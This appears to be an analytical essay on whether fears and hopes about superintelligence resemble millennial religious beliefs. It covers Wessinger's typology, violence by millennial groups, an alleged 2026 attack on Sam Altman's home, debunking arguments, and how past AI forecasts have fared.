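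Wessinger's peaceful examples are people who chanted or prayed to prevent nuclear war and divine punishment, whereas Yudkowsky wants laws, which could in principle work by ordinary means to keep a company from training a dangerous system. But Wessinger also includes people who use violence to avert the apocalypse, so supernatural methods are not essential. If the term requires only an expected disaster and a plan to prevent it, though, it also covers campaigners for nuclear disarmament and astronomers who track asteroids, and tells us little about AI doomers in particular.

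Avertive millennialism is more specific because believers expect a collective salvation once they have averted the disaster. Yudkowsky once held the hopeful half of this belief, writing in 2000 that the Singularity was a good thing and that people should help make it happen. Brennan calls him one of the most "profoundly anti-death" people they have ever met. Someone who thinks researchers will learn to control superintelligence, and that it will then abolish death and scarcity for everyone, meets the condition of collective salvation. As with Kurzweil, it is doubtful whether such a person also believes in a superhuman agent or plan, because people would have to build the agent themselves.

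How long the campaigners want the halt to last therefore matters, because in this belief the same technology brings both the danger and the salvation. Someone who wants to delay superintelligence until it is safe can still look forward to the paradise, but someone who wants never to build it has given that up and is at most an avertive apocalypticist. Many people also think a wonderful future is possible but are not confident it will come. Someone who gives it a one-in-five chance lacks the certainty about a superhuman plan that Wessinger's 1998 draft attributes to both of her types.

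Torres fits catastrophic millennialism no better than the people they criticise. Torres regards the promised utopia as an illusion and expects its pursuit to end in human extinction. They think that even the best outcome of the race would leave our species "sidelined, marginalized, disempowered and eliminated".

In 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko argued that a future AI devoted to ending suffering might punish anyone who had known it was possible and had not helped to build it. It could punish even the dead by recreating them in a simulation. This scenario, known as Roko's Basilisk, has a superhuman agent, a saved group and a hell, so it is much closer to millennialism than the extinction forecast is. It is not catastrophic millennialism, because the AI does not have to destroy the world first. It was also not doctrine on LessWrong, where Yudkowsky banned the subject and said that the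 post had caused some readers psychological damage.

### Leaders who promise both

Some of the most prominent speakers on AI belong to both camps or to neither. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in February 2022 that people could build human-level AI, colonise space and cure all human diseases. In May 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Elon Musk said in April 2023 that AI had a non-trivial chance of destroying civilisation, and he continued to invest in AI.

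Lagerkvist and colleagues attribute this mixture to what they call prophetic memory, a stock of habits and phrases from the biblical prophets that speakers reuse without noticing. The prophets of the Hebrew Bible also announced both ruin and rescue. Even their worst warnings gave some reason for hope, because a God who still sent prophets had not abandoned the people, and the people might yet avert the disaster. Lagerkvist and colleagues suggest that AI leaders reassure the public in a similar way, by describing a frightening technology and presenting themselves as the people who understand it and can make it safe. They add that such talk seems to attract investment rather than deter it.

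Their evidence for a specifically biblical pattern is weak. They searched for material that combined AI with words such as "apocalypse" and "doomsday", so they were bound to find apocalyptic language, and they do not claim to have surveyed everything such leaders say. They also treat Altman's "we'll see in the coming years" as an echo of the biblical seers, although they admit that the phrase sounds commonplace, and most executives talk about the future this way.

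The parallel with conditional prophecy is more useful because it describes avertive belief. Altman thinks that disaster is possible, that careful development can prevent it, and that abundance will follow. In this he resembles an avertive millennialist, although he proposes to avert the danger by building the dangerous technology himself. His optimism about progress places him at least as close to Wessinger's progressive type as to the avertive one. Musk's remark gives only a probability, which is not enough to classify him.

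### When millennialists turn violent

Wessinger developed her categories both to classify beliefs and to explain why some groups kill or die for their beliefs. In her 1998 draft, she suggests that a catastrophic millennial group is likely to commit violence when its members feel persecuted by outsiders and also see themselves failing to reach their goal. The danger grows if they give up on saving anyone outside the group.

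She later sorted the groups involved in violence into three categories, according to their situation when it occurred.

- *Fragile groups* suffer from internal weaknesses as well as outside pressure, and use violence to keep their ultimate concern from failing. At Jonestown in 1978, Jim Jones was addicted to drugs and the community was struggling economically. A visit by the US congressman Leo Ryan, who left with several defectors, was the final pressure. Members killed Ryan and four others, and more than nine hundred people then died by murder and suicide.
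- *Assaulted groups* are attacked because outsiders consider them dangerous. US federal agents raided the Branch Davidians near Waco, Texas, in February 1993 and besieged them for 51 days. Seventy-six Davidians died on the last day, when the FBI used tanks and gas and the building burned.
- *Revolutionary movements* fight to overthrow the existing order. Wessinger's example is al-Qā‘ida, which wanted to drive out foreign powers and restore a caliphate modelled on the early Muslim community.

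A group can move between categories. Wessinger argues that the siege at first strengthened the Davidians' faith, because their leader, David Koresh, had prophesied such an attack. They felt persecuted but not defeated, and they kept trying to convert FBI negotiators. She thinks they probably became a fragile group only in their last minutes.

In 1996, the authorities avoided both conditions during an 81-day standoff with the Montana Freemen, an armed group that wanted to overthrow the US government. The FBI consulted Wessinger and other scholars, kept the pressure low and offered terms that let the Freemen continue their struggle in court. The Freemen came out peacefully, as Wessinger would have predicted, though one success does not prove her hypothesis.

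Wessinger also warns against expecting violence from millennialists in general. J. Gordon Melton, another scholar of new religions, reminded her several times early in her research that such movements are not necessarily violent, and she agrees. She chose her cases because violence had occurred or threatened, so they cannot show how often millennialists turn to violence.

Wessinger's hypothesis applies only partly to AI doomers. Those who want to halt AI development can see their goal failing every time a company releases a more powerful model. Their opponents mock them, but this is much less severe than the siege at Waco. They also can't turn inward as the Jonestown residents did, because withdrawing wouldn't protect them from a superintelligence that kills everyone, so they have to persuade outsiders. Mass suicide would not serve their ultimate concern, which is human survival. The more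 likely danger is an attack on an AI company, which might seem to serve it.

### Hughes's forecast and the attack on Altman's home

James Hughes predicted in 2012 that violent confrontation over transhumanism was becoming more likely. He did not expect most of it to come from Singularitarians who feared AI. He was puzzled that so few of them had done more than give a couple of dollars to friendly AI research. He thought they saw the computer as their tool for change, had not grown up with guns or served in the military, and rarely lived near people who shared their views.

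Hughes was more worried about apocalyptic Christians and radical opponents of technology, and some of these opponents had already turned to violence. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, killed three people and injured 23 with mail bombs because he thought technology threatened human nature. By the time Hughes wrote, anarchist groups inspired by Kaczynski had claimed a shooting in Italy and attempted bombings of nanotechnology laboratories in Mexico and Switzerland. Their manifesto named dozens of targets, including Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, even though the institute wanted to make AI safe.

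One of Hughes's reasons for calm has since weakened, because many people who worry about AI now live close together in the San Francisco Bay Area. Brennan told RNS about regularly going to parties where about half the guests think the other half are "driving humanity extinct".

In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home in San Francisco, injuring nobody. Police soon arrested a 20-year-old outside OpenAI's offices, where he had allegedly threatened to kill everyone inside. By May, prosecutors had charged him with 13 felonies, including attempted murder. In a podcast interview that January, he had called himself an "AI safetyist" and named Yudkowsky as an influence. He had also discussed violence against technology leaders on an anti-AI chat server. His parents and lawyer said he had a history of mental illness.

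If the charges are true, a person who feared extinction from AI turned to violence. That would not confirm Wessinger's hypothesis, which concerns groups that feel persecuted, because the allegations describe one man acting alone. AI safety advocates overwhelmingly condemned the attack, and Yudkowsky insisted that "only law can prevent extinction". His ideas may still have influenced the suspect, but that would not mean that Yudkowsky recruited or directed him.

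Wessinger's work fits the reaction to the attack better than the attack itself. Andreessen blamed "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" and posted a picture of the murderer Charles Manson, while Yudkowsky put some of the blame on accelerationists. Wessinger found this dualism in both millennial groups and their opponents. She thinks the word "cult" helped federal agents at Waco believe that the public would accept their assault. If she is right that feeling persecuted makes violence more likely, calling a largely peaceful movement a murderous cult could increase the risk.

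### Beliefs about the end and support for extreme action

In *End of world beliefs are common* (2026), the psychologist Matthew Billet and three colleagues investigated how expectations of the end affect people who never join a movement, something case studies cannot show. They developed a questionnaire in six pilot studies with 2,079 participants, then ran a preregistered main study with 1,409. The samples included Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and nonreligious people.

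According to one study, about a third of Americans believe that the world will end within their lifetime. The study covered economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal and technological risks. People's beliefs about the end of the world predicted how serious they thought these risks were, how much risk they would tolerate and whether they would support extreme action against them.

According to an article on longform.social, people's beliefs about what kind of end to expect predicted their responses to threats such as climate change, nuclear war and AI. Dread does not always lead to action. The University of British Columbia's press release *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* gives the example of young people whose dread of climate catastrophe weakens their motivation to tackle it.

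The study surveyed the general public, and supporting extreme action in a questionnaire is very different from throwing a firebomb. It also doesn't show whether the beliefs cause the attitudes. Billet told DW, the German broadcaster, that people who believe they have a personal role in the apocalypse, and that a utopia will follow, can tolerate threats that others find distressing. This description fits an AI executive who warns of extinction but keeps building better than it fits a campaigner who wants him to stop.

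## Whether the comparison bears on the truth of AI forecasts

Some critics treat the similarity between AI forecasts and millennial beliefs as a reason to disbelieve the forecasts.

1. Forecasts that AI will soon destroy or perfect the world have the form of millennial beliefs.
2. Past beliefs of that form have failed.
3. So AI forecasts deserve little credence.

This is a debunking argument, an argument against a belief based on its origins or its resemblance to other beliefs rather than its content.

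### Who makes the argument

In *The AI messiah*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Briggs (2022) imagines a man who announces that God is coming, perhaps in 20 years and perhaps in 200. People will have heaven on earth if they have prepared and will die if they haven't. Briggs thinks that most arguments for spending heavily on AI alignment (research into giving AI the goals its makers intend) have the same form. He gives such arguments almost no weight because every earlier argument of this form turned out to be wrong.

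*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, a more detailed essay on the same forum by an undergraduate in philosophy and religious studies, compares apocalyptic evangelicals, climate scientists and AI researchers. The evangelicals rely on the Bible, which has no record of yielding accurate predictions. Climate scientists rely on observed causes and effects, and all 17 of the older climate models in one review correctly projected warming, ten of them at about the right rate. The essay places AI researchers closer to the evangelicals. Its evidence includes a 1973 British report, which found that most people in the field were disappointed with 25 years of work, and Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, which cost $850 million and ended unsuccessfully in 1992.

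The essay concludes that the philosopher Toby Ord was unjustified in estimating a 10% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe within a century, a hundred times his estimate for climate change. Its author is 95% sure of the parallel with religion but unsure how much it should reduce the credibility of such forecasts, and still considers AI dangerous in more ordinary ways.

The argument counts against optimists as much as doomers. Kurzweil also expects a new world soon, and his record lends that forecast little support. In 2022, Luu reviewed the predictions of well-known futurists, including Kurzweil, and found both their results and their reasoning generally wrong, as Luu recounts in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* An accelerationist who dismisses doomers as an apocalypse cult has to explain why the same reasoning doesn't apply to the technocapital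 singularity.

### How good the likeness is

The first premise is true of only some forecasts, since a forecast of extinction alone includes no salvation. Briggs avoids this problem by including both heaven and ruin, so his example is a fair sketch of avertive millennialism.

Thomas Moynihan, who has written a history of the idea of human extinction, considers extinction fundamentally different from apocalypse. He writes in *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* that an apocalypse completes the moral order of the universe, whereas extinction ends it, because the creatures who care about right and wrong disappear while the physical universe continues without them. He thinks the idea of extinction is distinctly modern.

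Moynihan nevertheless finds religious echoes in both camps. Late medieval theologians such as William of Ockham imagined a God of unlimited power, and distinguished everything God could do from the orderly way God had behaved. He thinks this resembles today's distinction between unaligned and aligned superintelligence. He compares accelerationists to the Brethren of the Free Spirit, medieval radicals who believed that the divine is above morality and that they could become divine by rejecting moral restraint.

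A real danger could also produce such echoes. In a comment on *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a reply to his essay, Briggs singled out one response as underrated. It holds that the risk from AI is real but so strange that nobody knows how to explain it, so people fall back on stories they already understand. In a culture shaped by Christianity, many of those stories have a messiah. If this is right, the first premise is true but is not evidence for or against AI being dangerous. Briggs still regards the match as at least an exceptional coincidence.

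### The genetic fallacy

Judging a claim true or false by where it came from is the genetic fallacy. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, report that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning AI researcher, has attributed his concern about extinction to being "mildly depressed". His mood may well explain why he worries, but someone who isn't depressed could examine the arguments for extinction risk and find them sound.

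Scholars have had this dispute before, about the modern belief in progress. In 1949 the German philosopher Karl Löwith argued that this belief was only secularized Christian eschatology, and that its defenders therefore had no right to present it as a product of reason. Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that people had formed the idea for themselves. He argued that as the apocalypse kept failing to arrive, they began to see history as something they made through their own discoveries and inventions. But Christianity had taught them to expect an account of where history is going, and they stretched the idea of progress to supply one. Moynihan sides with Blumenberg and thinks something similar may be happening to the idea of existential risk.

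The origin of a belief can still matter, because if people would have come to hold it whether or not it was true, their holding it is poor evidence for it. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* argues along these lines, proposing that religious narratives explain why AI researchers keep promising too much. This is better than a bare appeal to origins, but the essay mostly shows that the religious and AI stories are alike. It does not show that the religious stories caused the researchers' errors, which could also have come from competition for funding or overconfidence. Critics would also still need to answer a researcher's technical argument, whatever made the researcher find it attractive.

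Moynihan concludes, more modestly, that people should be especially careful with the parts of AI debates that meet old religious needs. His main example is the expectation that an aligned superintelligence will give history a final, perfect answer, and he suspects that the ending of his own book has the same fault. But he insists that none of this makes the risks unreal, and he considers reducing them an inarguable priority.

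### Prophecies or technical forecasts

The second premise depends on a reference class, the set of past cases someone uses to estimate how often a kind of thing happens. The LessWrong user taw put the Singularity in the class of beliefs in "a new world, be it good or evil", and gave that class a success rate of zero. Yudkowsky answered in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* that the economist Robin Hanson had chosen a different class and so reached a rather different prediction. He called this problem "reference class tennis".

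It is easy to pick past cases that suit one's view. One reply to Briggs compared AI to the warning a physicist might have given about atomic weapons in 1942, and to the Spaniards' arrival in Mexico in 1519. The writer chose these cases because the upheaval came, so they also can't be used to estimate how often such warnings come true. Others choose much milder warnings. In *the doomers were right*, algon33 notes that the AI researcher Yann LeCun compared fears of AI doom to old fears about coffee. algon33 also questions whether past doomsayers were as wrong as people assume, and some were not, since machines did put many textile workers out of work.

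AI forecasts are only partly technical risk assessments. Fisher and Severini argue that believers and sceptics disagree mostly about questions that no engineering result settles, such as whether a non-biological intelligence is possible, how far ahead anyone can predict technology, and what path it follows over the long term. In an early example from 1909, the historian Henry Adams used the growth of coal extraction to predict that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Kurzweil also extends a curve, though he has far more data. Sceptics who expect the curve to flatten make the same sort of assumptions.

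The class of predictions closest to AI forecasts may be earlier warnings about technology. *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, Ben Landau-Taylor's April 2026 essay in Palladium, traces these back to the end of the First World War, when many people began to fear that modern weapons would destroy civilisation. Later generations feared nuclear fallout, overpopulation, the exhaustion of resources, pollution, nuclear winter and global warming. Landau-Taylor sees much the same pattern each time. Intellectuals describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough. Some of them then argue, on weaker grounds, that this could happen within a decade or two. Journalists and activists drop the caveats, and after 20 or 30 years most people lose interest, though no one has refuted the original argument.

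Landau-Taylor grants that each prediction has its own reasoning, which people should judge on its technical merits. He also accepts that technology's power to destroy has grown since 1918. He complains that AI doomers jump from "possible in principle" to "happening soon", and he asks for an argument that covers every step. This demand is reasonable and applies to any forecast, whether or not earlier predictions of apocalypse failed.

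Landau-Taylor's list of failed predictions is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the warnings may have prevented some of the disasters. By his own account, wealthy countries cleaned up their air and rivers after mandating new equipment in the 1970s. Global warming's place on the list is disputed. Landau-Taylor counts the fear that it will make the planet uninhabitable among the failures, while *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* uses climate science as its model of a trustworthy apocalyptic claim.

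### Forecasts that nobody could confirm

If a forecast of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it, so any list of past extinction forecasts contains only failures, however great the danger was. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, from the blog Cold Button Issues, uses this selection effect against Briggs. It draws on work by Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, who call the effect "anthropic shadow" and think it leads people to underestimate risks such as asteroids and supervolcanoes.

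One commenter disputed the reasoning with an analogy. Someone tosses a biased coin hundreds of times, and if it ever lands heads, a blue tile may turn red, which stands for extinction. People whose tile is still blue will, on average, have seen fewer heads than the coin's bias would suggest. They should still estimate the bias by counting heads, because the coin affects the tile only through the tosses they have counted. Likewise, once we know which catastrophes have happened, our survival should not change our estimate of how common they are. The blog's author answered that people can see a red tile but cannot observe their own extinction, and the two did not reach agreement.

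Even if the blog's author is right, the selection effect only makes the record of failed doom predictions somewhat less reassuring, and it gives no positive reason to expect doom. It also accounts for few of the actual failures, because people would have survived to notice if Christ had returned or if famine had brought down society in the 1970s. The effect doesn't support Singularitarians either, since a utopia would have plenty of witnesses.

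### How much the style of a warning should count

Suppose someone has studied the technical case and gives AI doom a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9. They notice that people talk about it in a millennial style, with prophets, a saved remnant and a final reckoning. To account for this, they should divide the share of true warnings that attract this style by the share of false alarms that do, and multiply their odds by the result. The figures below are illustrative and assume that 80% of false alarms attract this style.

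| Share of true warnings with the style | Odds multiplied by | New odds | New credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.125 | 1 to 8 | 11.1% |
| 60% | 0.75 | 1 to 12 | 7.7% |
| 10% | 0.125 | 1 to 72 | 1.4% |

If true warnings sound millennial nearly as often as false ones, the millennial style of a forecast of AI doom should hardly change anyone's mind about it. If true warnings rarely sound millennial, the style makes doom very unlikely. If they sound millennial more often than false ones, the style is slight evidence for the forecast. A debunker who shows that false alarms usually sound millennial therefore also needs to know how often true warnings do.

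The calculation also assumes that the original 10% estimate was made without considering the forecast's style. Someone who had already lowered their estimate because the forecast sounded religious would be counting the same evidence twice. And the better someone can check the technical argument for themselves, the less they can learn from its style.

Two of James Hughes's examples show how hard it would be to find the real figures. The first is Y2K, the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because old software stored years as two digits. Some Christians saw it as a portent of the end times, and secular survivalists bought generators and guns. Meanwhile, hundreds of thousands of engineers rewrote the software, and governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars. The day passed quietly, and many analysts believe that this work averted serious failures, although others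 dispute how much of it was necessary. Y2K could therefore count as either a true warning that people heeded or a false alarm. Its style is just as hard to classify, because survivalists and engineers were talking about the same fault.

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 did not lead to nuclear war, yet Hughes calls the apocalyptic anxiety of the time "entirely warranted". If he is right, a warning can be justified even when the disaster never happens, and a simple count of disasters would wrongly class this one as unjustified.

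Hughes also suggested in 2008 that there had perhaps been too little apocalyptic anxiety about new plagues to make governments prepare for them. After the Covid-19 pandemic, this looks like a case where a true warning lacked the apocalyptic style. A few cases like these are not enough to determine whether the share is nearer 10% or 90%.

### Setting the question of truth aside

Scholars of religion can reply that they never meant to settle whether the forecasts are true. Hughes says that his chapter does not judge the evidence for exponential change or for catastrophic risks. He says that not all talk of utopia and catastrophe is millennialist fantasy, and notes that fear of nuclear war has a real basis that fear of a prophesied supernatural event lacks. His subject is how millennial habits of thought affect people's judgement and conduct. He argues, for example, that apocalyptic fears of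 bioterrorism helped draw American money away from more likely threats such as pandemic flu.

A historian can legitimately explain what a belief means to people, and what they do because of it, without deciding whether it is true. But Hughes is not entirely neutral, because he describes four biases, and a bias is a departure from an accurate view. He says that people can accept his list and still disagree about whether a particular forecast is biased. To settle that disagreement, they need the technical assessment that his chapter leaves out.

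The comparison becomes a dismissal when someone uses it to lower a forecast's probability, or to choose a policy, without answering the argument for the forecast. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan criticizes Torres's description of longtermists and their allies as followers of a secular religion. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts, since people who believe AI might kill everyone within 30 years will worry about AI, and people who don't will worry more about climate change. Calling either group religious doesn't bring them closer to agreement. Torres has other objections, some of them ethical, but the religious label adds nothing to those either.

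The label is also too easy to apply. Moynihan observes that opponents of the climate movement call its scientists fanatics, and that conservatives say much the same of "woke" politics. Even when a scholar sets aside the question of truth in an introduction, readers may take the word "millennialism" to mean that a forecast is false, since in ordinary use it suggests people waiting for something that never comes.

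### What the record of AI forecasts shows

Debunkers often add that predictions about AI always fail, which fairly describes much of the field's history but not the recent past. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly.

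Todd's own forecasts were bolder than most. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the total had already reached $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, famous open questions in mathematics, in about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

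Other assessments are less favourable to AI forecasters. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their own scenario, in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. They found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, and later raised this to about 75%. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts one success among five settled predictions. The failures include Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the site deliberately tracks the most prominent predictions, whereas Todd relies largely on forecasting panels and surveys. Sceptics have also made prominent predictions that failed. Luu points out that Ed Zitron, a widely cited critic of AI, called Meta "kind of a dying company" in 2024, and that Meta's revenue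 grew by 22% the following year.

Todd's results weaken *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, which relies on disappointments from the 1970s to the 1990s. When a commenter pointed out that recent forecasts had been too cautious, the essay's author conceded that this made AI risk somewhat more credible. But the results are less decisive than the number of missed forecasts suggests, because the misses are not independent. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether a recent acceleration would last. It lasted, which made many forecasts too slow at once.

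Even a perfect record of forecasting capabilities would support only the part of the doom argument about imminence, by suggesting that very capable machines may arrive soon. Yudkowsky's argument also requires that such a machine would have goals incompatible with human survival and that people could not stop it. The forecasts Todd scored do not test either of these claims, or the optimists' claim that AI will abolish scarcity or death. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. A Singularitarian can accept that result and still expect the transformation in 2045.
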